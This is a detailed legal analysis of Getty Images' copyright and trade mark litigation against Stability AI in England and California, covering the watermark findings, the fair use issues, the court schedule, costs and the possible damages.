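Getty's own generator is probably its best evidence on both points. It shows that licensed pictures have value as training data, that a company can build a commercial product from them, and that photographers can receive a share, which Getty says it pays. It also makes Getty a direct competitor in image generation, not only in photographs. Thomson Reuters was in a similar position because it had used its headnotes to train its own search tool.

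Getty's own image generator doesn't settle whether Stability harmed a market for training licences. Getty launched its first generator in 2023, after Stability had trained and released Stable Diffusion. The generator could still count as evidence because Section 107 covers potential markets, but licences that Getty sold to other developers before August 2022 would be more persuasive. Getty's use of its own library also doesn't show what an outside company would pay for it. Getty would need to produce its contracts to show that, and Stability has asked about the revenue and licensing of the photographs on the list.

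Stability might also argue that licensing on the scale of LAION-5B was impossible because it would have needed permission from millions of owners, most of whom have no licensing department. This argument is weaker for Getty's pictures, since Getty has a price list and a sales team. A company could have licensed those pictures or left them out.

The government has argued more broadly that only the largest companies could afford licences. Albanese (2026) reports in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* that it also fears paid licensing would put American AI companies at a disadvantage. Getty can point to Bria, a developer far smaller than the leading AI companies, which works with licensed pictures.

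If Thompson follows Alsup on dilution and licensing, Getty is likely to lose the training claim, because it would have little left to argue under the fourth factor. If she follows Chhabria on dilution, Getty has a real chance, but it will need much better evidence of harm than its complaint contains. It doesn't need to win on licence fees if it can show that generated pictures have taken a large part of its sales.

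### Other cases that could decide the question first

The Ninth Circuit has not yet ruled on whether training a generative model is fair use, but *Kadrey* could give it the opportunity. MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked Chhabria in June 2026 to authorise an appeal. They needed his permission because part of their case against Meta was still going on. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* describes their argument that other judges had already reached different conclusions. A decision on such an appeal before Getty's trial in January 2028 would bind Thompson, and it could settle whether dilution counts. Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) notes that the question was still open across the country in early November 2026.

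Other judges in Thompson's district may rule sooner. In a lawsuit over the Mosaic language models, the defendants asked for summary judgment and gave notice of a hearing on 30 October 2026. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, filed a brief supporting them. Like *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, the lawsuit is about text, and a ruling in it would be no more binding on Thompson than the rulings in those cases.

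*Andersen v. Stability AI* is much closer to Getty's case, because it concerns Stability's training of Stable Diffusion on pictures from LAION's datasets. In January 2023, the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other artists sued Stability, Midjourney (an image company) and DeviantArt (a website where artists post their work), and they later added Runway. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the original claims that October, as he recounts in a later ruling in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd*. The artists revised their complaint, and copyright claims are now going ahead against all four companies.

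Orrick will hear arguments on 29 September 2027 about summary judgment and whether the artists can represent a wider class. The hearing has been postponed twice in 2026, most recently despite Stability's opposition, and PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) quotes his warning: "I do not expect to grant any further continuances." He could be the first judge to decide whether training Stable Diffusion was fair use, a few months before Getty's trial.

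Thompson does not have to follow his findings on how Stability trained the model, but they would be hard to ignore. They may be less relevant to market harm. An artist who sells drawings in a recognisable style mainly fears imitation, and probably has no record of licensing pictures to AI companies. Getty has such a record, so Stability could defeat the artists on the fourth factor and still have to answer Getty's evidence.

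## Watermarks in generated images: the claims in both courts

Getty's one success against Stability so far concerns its trade marks rather than its photographs. Joanna Smith held at trial that Stability had infringed the marks because early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes put an iStock or Getty Images watermark on generated pictures. The model had learned the watermarks from Getty's pictures during training. In California, six of Getty's seven counts rely on the same watermarks, and on 23 April 2026 Judge Trina Thompson let five of those six counts go ahead.

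A trade mark identifies the business that a product comes from, so Getty can win these claims without a ruling on whether the training was lawful. It also gains less by winning them, because Stability can comply by keeping the watermarks off the images its model generates and could still train on the unwatermarked copies that Getty's customers publish. Getty alleges in its California complaint that Stability also took pictures from those customers' websites.

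### The result in England

Getty relied on five UK trade mark registrations, three for the name Getty Images and two for iStock. It could establish infringement on three grounds under section 10 of the Trade Marks Act 1994.

NIPC Law's *Getty Images (US) Inc and others v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) quotes section 10(1), which covers the use in trade of an identical sign for identical goods or services. The owner doesn't have to prove anyone was confused. Under section 10(2), the sign or the goods may be merely similar, but the owner has to show the public is likely to be confused, for instance by thinking the two businesses are connected. Section 10(3) protects a mark that has a reputation against anyone who takes unfair advantage of it or harms its distinctiveness or good name, even if nobody is confused.

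Mondaq's *Getty Images v Stability AI focus on trade mark infringement* reports that Getty succeeded in part under sections 10(1) and 10(2) and failed under section 10(3). According to CMS, Getty won on the iStock mark and, for version 2.1 only, on the Getty Images mark.

| Version of Stable Diffusion | iStock watermark | Getty Images watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, through Stability's own services | Getty won | Getty did not win |
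| Version 2.1 | Getty did not win | Getty won |
| XL and version 1.6 | Getty did not win | Getty did not win |

The words "through Stability's own services" exclude most early downloads. The CompVis researchers had put version 1 on their own GitHub and Hugging Face pages, and Stability's website linked to those pages. Getty argued that the links made Stability responsible for those downloads, but the judge thought they were only directions to the model.

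### How Getty proved that watermarks appeared

For each version of Stable Diffusion, Getty had to prove that at least one image generated in the UK had carried each watermark. This threshold was low partly because Stability never argued that the number of watermarked images was too small to matter. Stability did argue that Getty had failed to prove a single example in the UK, and that nobody would get a watermark without trying to.

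The best evidence came from ordinary users. Getty had collected 26 generated pictures with a Getty Images watermark and others with an iStock one, mostly from posts online. One user had asked for a "photo of two girls hugging". Another, in August 2022, had asked for "vector art" of a factory with carbon capture equipment on its smokestack, and at least one of the four results had an iStock watermark. But few of the posts showed which version had made the picture. The judge was prepared to infer that some of the iStock pictures came from version 1, and four of the Getty Images ones came from version 2.1. These are the two combinations of version and watermark on which Getty won.

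None of these users was known to be in the UK. The judge did not think this mattered much, because the model works the same way everywhere.

Getty also ran experiments, in which Emma Varty, a solicitor at its law firm, worked with Professor Farid to find prompts that would produce watermarks. Some were captions copied from Getty's websites, some were captions that ChatGPT had reworded, and Varty made up the rest, including one about "Fred Smith of Brittingham Hotspur" celebrating a win over Arsenal. Many of the prompts produced watermarks on versions 1.2 to 2.1. Professor Brox compared the exercise, without meaning it as a criticism, to an "adversarial attack", in which researchers try to force a model into a particular result. The experiments proved that watermarks could appear, but not how often they did.

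The experiments would help Getty only if real people wrote prompts like these. Getty pointed to its own image generator, where 690 of about 470,000 prompts shared five or more words with a Getty caption. Stability replied with 10,000 prompts that people had typed into XL and version 1.6. Only one matched, and it was a phrase anyone might write, "a flower in the middle of the desert". Andrea Gagliano, who runs AI at Getty, accepted under questioning that people use the two products differently. The judge found no evidence that anyone had got a watermark from Stable Diffusion by pasting in a Getty caption.

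Varty's shorter prompts helped Getty more. Some included the words "news photo", and Getty had an example of a real person adding those words to a prompt for a picture of Donald Trump in jail. That person had used version 1.5, which was not part of the case. The judge still thought it reasonable to infer that people in the UK had typed the same words into other versions, and that at least one user of versions 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 2.1 had got a Getty Images watermark as a result.

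Law360's *Getty Gets Pyrrhic Victory In UK Stability AI Case* reports that there was no evidence of a single UK user generating a watermark. That is right if it means direct evidence, since Getty had no picture it could trace to the UK. But civil courts decide what is more likely than not, and with so many users and a known fault in the model, it seems safe to infer that at least one UK user generated a watermark.

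Getty did much worse with the later models, XL and version 1.6. Its 2,600 attempts to get a watermark out of them, using prompts designed for the purpose, all failed. Other experiments, meant for the copyright claim over generated images, produced one watermarked picture from XL and three from version 1.6. Getty also had a picture of a steampunk musician that seemed to come from XL, but Stability's staff had made it in March 2023, the month before the first public release. In messages, they were discussing whether to launch "a new model that produces Getty watermarks", and they were already working on removing the watermarks from the training data. The messages show that Stability knew about the problem and help explain why Getty could not prove it in the finished product.

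No one established how common the watermarks were. Stability put 1,000 prompts written by real users into four versions of the model, made 4,000 pictures with each and found no watermarks. Both experts thought the sample leaned towards artists, who are less likely to ask for anything like a news photograph. Brox accepted that it probably understated how often watermarks appeared.

### Stability or the user

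A company infringes a trade mark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communications. A business that only provides the means for someone else to use the mark is usually not liable. Stability said it only provided the means, because the user chooses the prompt and generates the picture.

The judge disagreed and held Stability responsible because it controlled what the model was trained on. This seems right for DreamStudio. Users who get a watermark have not asked for one and may not be able to remove it. The user who wanted a Japanese temple garden complained that even telling the model to leave out text did not work. Stability's computers make the picture and send it to the customer, much as a printer might deliver leaflets with another firm's logo in the corner.

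The argument is harder to apply to someone who downloads the model and runs it on their own computer, because Stability never sees the picture. But the user still doesn't choose the watermark. Getty had also given up any complaint about prompts that included its trade marks, which would have been the best examples of users causing the watermarks themselves.

Fairhurst thinks this finding could encourage publishers if copyright fails to protect their work. A newspaper might use it against a chatbot that invents stories and puts the newspaper's name on them. It would be less useful to a publisher whose articles were in the training data but whose name never appears in the output.

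### Why the reputation claim failed

Stability accepted that Getty's marks were distinctive and had a reputation in the UK, so the dispute under section 10(3) was about harm and unfair advantage. To show harm to a mark's distinctiveness, an owner needs evidence that customers have changed their buying behaviour, or a serious likelihood that they will. Getty's evidence that users recognised its watermark and found it annoying or funny fell some way short of that.

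Getty also said the watermarks would damage its reputation, because people can use Stable Diffusion to make pornography, violent pictures and propaganda. On the first day of the trial, the judge ruled that this allegation did not cover child sexual abuse material. Two days later Getty asked to add it, and she refused. The Court of Appeal agreed with her first ruling.

The argument works only if the offensive content and the watermark appear on the same picture. Getty's experiments did produce a watermarked picture labelled "Not Safe For Work", but the user was Getty's own solicitor. The judge rejected the whole section 10(3) claim.

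Getty also sued for passing off, an older remedy against a business that misleads customers into thinking its goods come from, or are connected with, somebody else. The judge did not rule on this claim. That probably made little difference to Getty, since the claim concerned the same watermarks on the same pictures.

### Historic findings and a refused appeal

Joanna Smith called her findings on trade marks "both historic and extremely limited in scope", historic because they concerned the early versions and limited because she could not say how many watermarks had appeared. By December 2025 Stability had retired all the versions that infringed. A separate inquiry will decide what damages Stability owes.

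In a ruling of 16 December 2025, the High Court judge refused Stability permission to appeal. Two of its three grounds challenged her findings about what had happened in the UK. She had reviewed that evidence at length and saw no prospect of another court overturning her.

Stability's remaining ground concerned the average consumer, the hypothetical customer whose point of view an English court takes when it compares a sign with a trade mark. A watermark is meant to make a picture unusable and to show who can license it. Stability argued that most people who see one throw the picture away, so they are not looking at the watermark as consumers. It also said it would be illogical to read a stray watermark as identifying who made the picture.

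The judge replied that a consumer could respond to both purposes at once, and that Stability had called no evidence to the contrary. She thought the argument about logic assumed a more sophisticated consumer than the law does. Her answer is fair, because a person trying an image generator for the first time in 2022 might well have thought that Getty had something to do with it, even though anyone who follows AI would guess that the watermark came from the training data.

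Stability could still ask the Court of Appeal itself for permission. Popple and Acton thought an appeal could clarify the risk for AI companies generally, but that losing it would turn a finding about a few old models into a precedent that binds other judges. It is not clear whether Stability asked. Pinsent Masons, writing in the week of the November hearing, describe Getty's appeal as about copyright and do not mention trade marks, which suggests the trade mark findings were not before the court.

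Getty had its own conditional appeal, which sought to reopen the reputation claim if Stability got permission to appeal on trade marks. As far as is known, Stability never got that permission.

### What the Californian judge had to decide

Thompson's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) came at a much earlier stage of litigation than the English judgment. Thompson had to assume that the facts alleged in Getty's complaint were true, and she heard no witnesses. She did not find that any American customer had seen a watermark or been misled by one, and Stability can dispute all of these allegations at trial.

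Stability asked the judge to dismiss counts two to seven. At the hearing on 7 April 2026, it argued that garbled pictures with Getty's watermark did not break trade mark law or the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (Eslinger, 2026, *Stability AI Says Garbled Pics Don't Support Getty Claims*). She dismissed only count two.

### False copyright information

Count two concerns copyright management information (CMI), such as a credit or watermark that identifies a work's author or owner. Section 1202(a) of the US Copyright Act, which the Digital Millennium Copyright Act added, forbids providing false CMI. A plaintiff must show that the defendant knew the information was false and intended to "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal infringement".

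Getty argued that a Getty watermark is false when it appears on a picture Getty never owned. It said in its written opposition that Stability was "well aware" of how easily the model produced these watermarks. Thompson accepted that the complaint adequately alleged knowledge, but she found nothing in it to suggest that Stability wanted the watermarks to help anyone infringe copyright or conceal infringement. Getty seemed to accept in the complaint that the watermarks were accidental by-products of training.

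She contrasted this with *Splunk v. Cribl* (2023), in which a company had allegedly copied a competitor's source code and then put its own copyright notice on its website to disguise the copying. Stable Diffusion instead put the owner's name on the picture, and it is hard to see how that hides anything. Many users learned from the watermarks that Stability had trained on Getty's pictures.

Thompson gave Getty until 7 May 2026 to amend the claim. Getty would have needed evidence of a purpose, and the internal messages from the English case are evidence against one, since they show Stability's staff trying to remove the watermarks. It is not clear whether Getty amended the claim. The newest item in Law360's list of reports on the case, *Getty Images (US), Inc. v. Stability AI, Ltd. et al*, and the newest post about the case on ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld are both about the April ruling. If Getty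 missed the deadline, it could still ask to bring the claim back if Stability's documents turn out to contain better evidence, because Thompson dismissed it without prejudice.

Getty might have had an easier time with section 1202(b), which covers removing or altering CMI. In a civil case under that section, it can be enough that the defendant had reasonable grounds to know the removal would help somebody infringe. At the start of its complaint, Getty accuses Stability of removing CMI, but none of its seven counts is for that. The cases Getty cited to Thompson on intent were about section 1202(b), and she declined to apply them to a claim about false information. Stability's messages about a "Dewatermarked" dataset could be relevant to a removal claim if staff had erased watermarks from pictures, but much less so if they had only left the watermarked pictures out.

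### Confusion about who made the picture

Count three is trade mark infringement under federal law. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant used the mark in commerce and that consumers are likely to be confused. Courts in California weigh eight factors to decide whether confusion is likely, including how similar the marks are and whether the two companies compete. Because these factors depend so much on evidence, judges rarely dismiss such claims at the start.

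Thompson relied on Getty's allegations in the complaint that it has used its mark since 1995, that generated pictures compete with its own, and that several users reported the distorted watermark. She thought it reasonable to assume that people who saw a picture with that watermark "might be confused to some extent", which was enough at this stage.

It won't be enough at trial, where Getty will have to show that confusion is probable and not confined to a handful of people. Its examples of users are less helpful than they first appear. One user captioned a picture on Reddit "Getty images, really?", in a post that was also in evidence in London. That person recognised the name but does not seem to have believed that Getty made or approved the picture. A survey of people who had never heard of training data would help Getty more.

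### Why *Dastar* did not stop the claim

Count four is for false designation of origin, which means misleading people about where goods come from. In response, Stability relied mainly on *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003). Fox had let its copyright in a television series about the Second World War lapse. Dastar copied the tapes, edited them and sold the edited version under its own name. Fox could no longer sue for copyright infringement, so it claimed that Dastar had misled people about the origin of the videos.

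The Supreme Court ruled against Fox. It held that the "origin" of goods means the producer of the physical product, which was Dastar, not the creator of the content. Otherwise an owner could use trade mark law to control a work after the copyright had run out.

Stability said Getty was presenting a copyright claim as a trade mark claim. It argued that the watermark on a generated picture is part of the picture's content, like a signature painted into a copied landscape, and that under *Dastar* trade mark law does not protect content.

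Thompson rejected this. She held that the goods are the generated pictures, which Stability supplies to paying subscribers, so a false name on them is a false statement about the origin of goods. She also distinguished passing off, which is selling your own product under someone else's name, from reverse passing off, which is selling someone else's product under your own. Dastar was accused of reverse passing off. Getty accuses Stability of passing off, and *Dastar* does not bar that kind of claim.

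Her explanation is a little muddled, because she describes the watermarked pictures as lacking any attribution to Getty, when Getty's complaint is that they carry its name. The distinction still holds, because a Getty Images watermark on a picture Getty had nothing to do with may mislead a customer about who produced it, whether or not Stability copied any photograph.

Stability's best precedent is probably the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Slep-Tone v. Wired for Sound* (2017). A company had copied karaoke tracks, and the original maker's logo appeared on the screen when people played them. The court held that *Dastar* barred the original maker's claim, because the logo came with the copied content and did not mislead anyone about who had made the physical copy. Thompson answered that the original maker had not alleged the right kind of confusion, whereas Getty had.

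A better reason to treat the cases differently is that the karaoke logo was on a track its owner had made, while most of the pictures in Getty's case are new. But the more Getty argues that a generated picture reproduces one of its photographs, the more the watermark looks like copied content and the closer the case comes to *Slep-Tone*. Getty's trade mark claims are therefore stronger for pictures that resemble nothing in its library.

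### Whether Getty is a household name

Counts five and seven allege trade mark dilution under federal and Californian law. Dilution means weakening a famous mark or harming its reputation, even if nobody is confused. Only marks that the general public widely recognises qualify, and Thompson used the courts' usual test of whether the mark is a "household name".

Thompson found that Getty had alleged enough. In its complaint, Getty cited 2.8 billion searches a year on its website, more than 708,000 customers in the previous year and eight registered marks, the earliest from 2002. She noticed that Getty had not said how many ordinary Americans recognise the name, but thought that the other facts made wide recognition plausible.

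These may be the hardest of the surviving counts to win. Getty sells mainly to businesses, and 2.8 billion searches could come from a fairly small number of picture editors who search constantly. Its credit line appears in newspapers everywhere, but readers don't necessarily notice it. Thompson herself cited a case in which Pinterest lost on this point after a trial, even though it had 25 million monthly users. Getty will probably need a survey here too.

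Count six is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It largely follows the trade mark claim, because a breach of another law counts as an unlawful practice. Thompson also had to decide whether it was only a copyright claim under a different name, since federal copyright law overrides such state claims. She let it continue because Getty alleges something beyond copyright infringement, that many of its clients are likely to think Stability is affiliated with Getty.

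### Differences between the two courts

The English ruling does not bind Thompson, and the laws differ most on reputation. In London, Stability conceded that Getty's marks had a reputation, which under UK law means only that a significant part of the relevant public knows them. Getty lost because it could not prove the rest of its case. In California, Getty must show that its marks are famous among the general public, a much harder standard to meet. But since 2006 federal law has required only that dilution be likely, without proof of economic loss. If Getty can prove fame, its lack of evidence about lost customers would matter less than it did in England.

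Both courts assess confusion from an ordinary customer's point of view, but Joanna Smith decided the question herself after a trial. In California, a jury will probably decide it after hearing from consumers or from experts who have surveyed them. A jury might be more receptive to Stability's argument that people would recognise the watermarks as glitches.

The two courts treated the question of who uses the mark very differently. It was one of Stability's main defences in London. In California, Stability also argued that Getty had not properly alleged "use in commerce". Thompson mentioned the argument but analysed confusion instead, and in discussing *Dastar* she simply described Stability as distributing the watermarked pictures. Stability can raise the point again, and it may do better with the downloaded versions, where it distributes the model and the user makes the picture.

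Getty can use some of what Stability said in England in its US lawsuit. Stability's lawyers accepted there that watermarks had appeared on version 1 pictures to a "non-trivial" extent, and their barrister said this referred to users worldwide. An American jury is likely to give that admission more weight than an English judge's inference about one unidentified person in the UK.

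## The US timetable, the costs and the remedies

Getty's Californian case should reach a jury on 18 January 2028, nearly five years after Getty first sued Stability in the United States. The amount at stake there is very uncertain, but far smaller than the trillions of dollars that simple multiplication gives. In England the trial is over, and Getty owes Stability several million pounds in legal costs.

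### The Californian schedule

Judge Thompson set the dates on 13 November 2025 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Case Management and Scheduling Order* (2025). The main ones are:

| Date | Stage | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 18 September 2026 | End of fact discovery | Each side obtains the other's documents and questions its witnesses under oath |
| 19 October 2026 | Deadline for private mediation | A neutral mediator helps the two sides look for a settlement |
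| 30 October 2026 | Opening expert reports | Experts give their opinions on matters such as training, consumer confusion and damages |
| 18 December 2026 | Rebuttal reports | Experts answer the other side's experts |
| 12 February 2027 | End of expert discovery | Lawyers finish questioning the experts |
| 12 March 2027 | Last day to file for summary judgment | Either side can ask Thompson to decide some or all of the case without a trial |
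| 13 July 2027 | Hearing on those requests | Lawyers argue them before Thompson |
| 2 December 2027 | Final pretrial conference | Thompson and the lawyers prepare for the trial |
| 18 January 2028 | Jury trial | Six to eight jurors hear the case over 14 days |

Judge Thompson adopted the dates the two sides had proposed up to May 2027. They had asked for a trial in November 2027. Getty expected it to last two or three weeks, and Stability expected one week. The trial should end on 9 February 2028, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI*.

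If the important facts are not in dispute, Thompson could rule on fair use at the July 2027 hearing, and that ruling might end the copyright claim before trial. Her hearing comes 11 weeks before Judge Orrick's in the artists' case, so she could be the first to decide whether training Stable Diffusion was fair use.

The parties can't change these dates by agreement alone. They need a good reason and Thompson's written consent, and they have to ask for an extension at least a week before the deadline. The earlier hearing on Stability's motion to dismiss took place on 7 April 2026 instead of 10 February. Nobody appears to have reported a change to the later dates, but that doesn't rule one out.

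### The evidence each side wanted

In their joint statement of November 2025, Getty Images and Stability AI listed the evidence they expected to seek. Getty wanted Stability's records of copying, storing and training on Getty's pictures, both from Getty's own websites and from those of its customers. It also wanted Stability's policies on using copyrighted material without consent, evidence of its attempts to filter out such material, and its financial results.

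Getty's most useful request may be for Stability's agreements with other companies over training material. If Stability paid someone else for pictures, it will find it harder to argue that there was no market for licences. Stability's policies also matter for damages, because an American jury can award much more if the infringement was wilful.

Getty already had many of Stability's documents from the English case. But English rules generally allow a party to use documents it obtained in a lawsuit only for that lawsuit, unless they were read out or referred to at a public hearing. Getty therefore had to ask for much of this material again.

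Stability's list was mostly about Getty. Stability wanted proof that Getty owns the photographs, and figures for their value and earnings. It also asked about Getty's corporate structure, image generator, lost sales and investigation of Stability's tools. Asking about the investigation makes sense because many of the watermarked pictures in the English case came from prompts that Getty's solicitor had written.

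Stability did not want to hand over evidence about the watermark claims until Thompson had ruled on its motion to dismiss them. Getty answered that most of the evidence it wanted was also relevant to the copyright claim. The ruling came on 23 April 2026, which left less than five months of fact discovery. If Stability withheld the evidence until then, Getty had little time to pursue the watermark claims, especially if it needed evidence from developers in Germany. Thompson cannot directly order a researcher in Munich to produce documents, so Getty would have to go through the German authorities.

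### Mediation and Getty's bankruptcy

The two sides chose to mediate after fact discovery because they thought they would be more likely to settle once they had seen each other's evidence. They picked Louis Meisinger, a retired judge, as mediator, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World.

It is unclear whether the mediation took place by 19 October or how it ended. Mediation is confidential, so a failed attempt may leave little public trace. It is also unclear what happened at the conference Thompson had scheduled for 5 November 2026, where she would normally have heard about the mediation and any problems with the timetable. There is no sign of a settlement. *Getty Images files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware* (Schrader, 2026), published four days after the mediation deadline, describes the Californian suit as still active and cites Getty's report on the quarter to 30 June for the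 fact that the two sides were exchanging evidence.

Getty Images (US), Inc., the plaintiff in California, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 21 October along with its parent company and other US companies in the group. Chapter 11 lets a company reorganise its debts while continuing to trade. It automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company but not those the company has brought, so Getty can continue suing Stability. Stability had made no claim against Getty in California when the two sides filed their joint statement.

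Getty needed the money, as the group had $51.6 million in cash and $2.1 billion of debt on 30 June, according to Getty Images' *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the US financial regulator. Under the bankruptcy plan, the Getty family and the investment firm Koch Equity Development would put in up to $533 million and take ownership. Creditors had until 30 November to vote on the plan, which most of the major lenders had already promised to support. Getty expected to complete the process by the end of 2026.

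If the plan goes through, Getty should be able to afford a trial in 2028, but the new owners could reasonably prefer a licensing deal with Stability to another year of legal fees, particularly if Getty loses its English appeal.

Stability can also quote Getty's own explanation of its bankruptcy. Getty blamed its difficulties on lawsuits by investors over rights to buy its shares, the collapse of its merger with Shutterstock, and the cost of its debt. Schrader reports that Getty called the pressures on iStock and its advertising agency business "manageable" and said they would not have caused the bankruptcy on their own. This doesn't contradict Getty's claim against Stability, since a company can lose sales without going bankrupt, but it won't help Getty persuade a jury that image generators have badly damaged its business.

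Getty's sales figures help it more. In the second quarter of 2026, revenue from creative pictures fell by 2.6% from a year earlier, while revenue from editorial pictures rose by 9.2%. Getty also had about a quarter fewer annual subscribers. This is roughly what one would expect if generated pictures were replacing generic stock photographs but not news photographs. However, the figures don't show whether customers left to use generated pictures or for some other reason, or which company's generator they used.

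### Getty's bill for the English trial

In England, the losing side usually pays most of the winner's legal costs. Both sides won something at trial, but Stability won much more. CMS reports that Joanna Smith thought dividing the costs issue by issue would be unworkable. She ordered Getty to pay 69.4% of Stability's total costs, with interest. Stability has to cover the rest, presumably because of Getty's success on trade marks.

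The costs order is on the "standard basis", so Stability can recover only costs that are reasonable and proportionate, and Getty gets the benefit of any doubt. If the parties can't agree on the amount, a costs judge assesses the bill. Because that takes time, Joanna Smith also ordered Getty to pay £4,395,656.89 on account, as an advance on the final sum.

The advance gives some idea of how much Stability spent. If it covered everything Getty owed, Stability's allowable costs would be about £6.3 million. The real figure is probably higher, because courts normally set the advance below the final bill they expect. Getty must also pay its own lawyers.

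Getty had probably paid the advance well before its bankruptcy, but whether it has paid the balance is unclear. According to Getty Images' *The Getty Family and Koch Equity Development Commit to Equity Investment* (2026), the reorganisation would deal with the group's "non-operating legal liabilities". This seems to mean mainly the investors' lawsuits, and Getty said it expected to keep paying its ordinary bills. If Getty still owes Stability money, Stability may have to wait to collect it from the companies in bankruptcy, but it could try to collect from the claimants that are not in bankruptcy.

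### The trade mark damages and Stability's promise

In the inquiry into damages for the watermarks, Getty could try to prove lost sales or ask for the fee a willing owner would have charged for the use.

Neither approach is likely to produce much money, because the judge's findings of infringement were so limited. It is also hard to imagine what Getty would have charged to let someone put its name on pictures it had nothing to do with. An inquiry could easily cost more in evidence and legal fees than it brings in, so Getty might decide not to pursue it. Popple and Acton call the trade mark victory "financially pyrrhic" because of the costs order.

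Getty did not get an injunction, a court order forbidding further infringement, because Stability had instead given undertakings, which are formal promises to the court. Breaking an undertaking can be contempt of court, as breaking an injunction can, so Getty lost little by not getting the injunction.

Getty also wanted the order to include a penal notice, a warning that anyone who disobeys may face a fine or prison. The judge refused because Stability had already promised not to infringe, and she thought a notice would be needlessly inflammatory. Getty had not identified any third parties who needed a warning either.

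### What a successful appeal would change

If Getty wins its copyright appeal, the Court of Appeal can reconsider who pays the costs of the trial. Getty would have a good case for no longer paying Stability's costs on the secondary infringement claim, and might recover some of its own. Stability might then have to return part of the £4.4 million.

Getty would probably not get all of it back. It accepted that it should pay for the three claims it dropped during the trial. Much of the evidence concerned those claims, and they may account for a large part of the bill. The Court of Appeal could also wait to see whether Getty establishes the rest of its secondary infringement claim before making a final decision on costs.

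Costs are a fairly small part of what Getty could gain. CMS point out that a successful appeal could lead to damages and an injunction against distributing the model in the UK. If Getty loses, the existing order will stand and Getty will normally have to pay Stability's costs of the appeal too.

### What Getty wants in California

In its complaint, Getty Images asks the California court for money, a permanent injunction and the destruction of every version of Stable Diffusion trained on its pictures without permission. It also asks for legal fees and interest.

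Getty can choose between actual and statutory damages for copyright infringement at any time before final judgment. Actual damages would cover its losses, such as licence fees it should have received, plus any profits Stability made from the infringement. Getty would need evidence of its losses, and a claim to profits may be worth little if Stability has not made any. Statutory damages don't require proof of loss and are set as a sum for each infringed work, within limits set by Congress.

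The jury picks the amount of statutory damages. Section 504 of the US Copyright Act sets the normal range at $750 to $30,000 for each work. If the infringement was wilful, the maximum is $150,000. If the infringer had no reason to think it was infringing, the minimum can fall to $200.

Stability's internal messages from 2022, in which staff expected complaints about copyrighted pictures, would help Getty argue that the copying was wilful. Stability can answer that it honestly and reasonably believed the training was fair use. Two federal judges have since held that other companies' training was fair use, which makes that answer credible.

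The award is per photograph, however many times Stability copied it. If Stability downloaded a picture, made a compressed version and trained four models on it, Getty still gets one award. Suing three Stability companies does not triple the amount if they are jointly liable for the same copying.

Registration dates also limit the damages Getty can claim. Under section 412 of the Act, Getty can recover statutory damages for a published photograph only if it was registered before the infringement began or within three months of publication. If Stability first copied a photograph published in 2015 in June 2022, and Getty registered it that October, Getty could sue but could claim only actual damages. Stability's use of the same photograph for a later model probably wouldn't make statutory damages available, because the Ninth Circuit held in *Derek Andrew v. Poof Apparel* (2008) that later infringements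 of the same kind continue the first one. Getty registered its whole database in November 2022, which was too late for the first versions of Stable Diffusion because the alleged infringement had already begun.

### Working out the statutory damages

The sensible starting point is the 25,647 registered photographs on Getty's list. Getty chose them, so it probably picked ones with early registrations. If every one of them qualified, the totals would be:

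| Award for each photograph | Total for 25,647 photographs |
|---|---|
| $750, the normal minimum | $19.2 million |
| $30,000, the normal maximum | $769 million |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $3.85 billion |

The range is too wide for the table to be much use as a prediction. In a more realistic example, Getty proves that Stability copied 20,000 of the photographs and that 18,000 of those were registered in time, and the jury awards $2,000 for each registered photograph. Getty would receive $36 million in statutory damages and could try to prove its actual losses on the other 2,000 photographs.

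Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors came to about $3,000 per book. At that rate, Getty would receive $77 million for the photographs on its list. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic was settling a claim over pirated books and could afford to pay. Stability raised $80 million in its June 2024 funding round, so it might not be able to pay even a few thousand dollars per photograph.

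Stability could argue for a much lower count of works because section 504 treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, which could matter for photographs registered in bulk. But in the Ninth Circuit, photographs can count separately if each has its own economic value. In *VHT v. Zillow* (2023), the court allowed separate awards for property photographs that their owner had registered in groups as a database. Getty licenses its pictures individually, so it should be able to meet that test.

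Multiplying the 12 million pictures Getty says Stability copied by $150,000 overstates the possible damages. The result is $1.8 trillion, or 1,800 times Stability's reported valuation in 2022. Getty found 12 million links but has not proved that Stability copied the picture at each one. It has identified registrations for only 25,647 pictures, about one in 470, and the deadline for amending its complaint to add more passed in March 2026. Even if Thompson let it add others, Getty would have to show that it owned or exclusively licensed each one and that the registration was early enough. The $150,000 is also the maximum for wilful infringement, and a jury that finds wilfulness can still award far less.

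### Damages for the watermarks

Getty Images seeks up to $2 million for each counterfeit trade mark, as an alternative to its actual damages and Stability's profits. Getty listed eight US registrations. Even if the court counted each one separately, the maximum for a single type of goods would be $16 million.

Getty may not qualify for any of that. A counterfeit has to be identical to the registered mark or almost impossible to tell from it, and many of the watermarks Stable Diffusion produced were smeared or misspelt. Without a counterfeit, Getty would have to rely on ordinary trade mark damages, which could include its losses and Stability's profits.

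Getty also asked for up to $25,000 for each piece of false copyright information. Thompson dismissed that claim in April 2026, so Getty can't recover this money unless it revives the claim.

### Destroying the models

Section 503(b) of the Copyright Act lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles "by means of which such copies" can be reproduced. It would clearly cover the photographs Stability stored for training if the copying was unlawful, but whether it covers the models is less clear. In the joint statement, Getty cites section 503(b) for destroying the infringing copies, but cites no section for its separate request about the models.

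Getty could argue that a model is an article for reproducing its photographs. That argument would be strongest if Getty could show that the model had memorised some of them. If a model can't reproduce any of the photographs on the list, Getty would need to persuade Thompson that destroying it was a fair remedy for the unlawful copying during training. She would have a lot of discretion, and might consider destruction excessive if Stability could pay damages.

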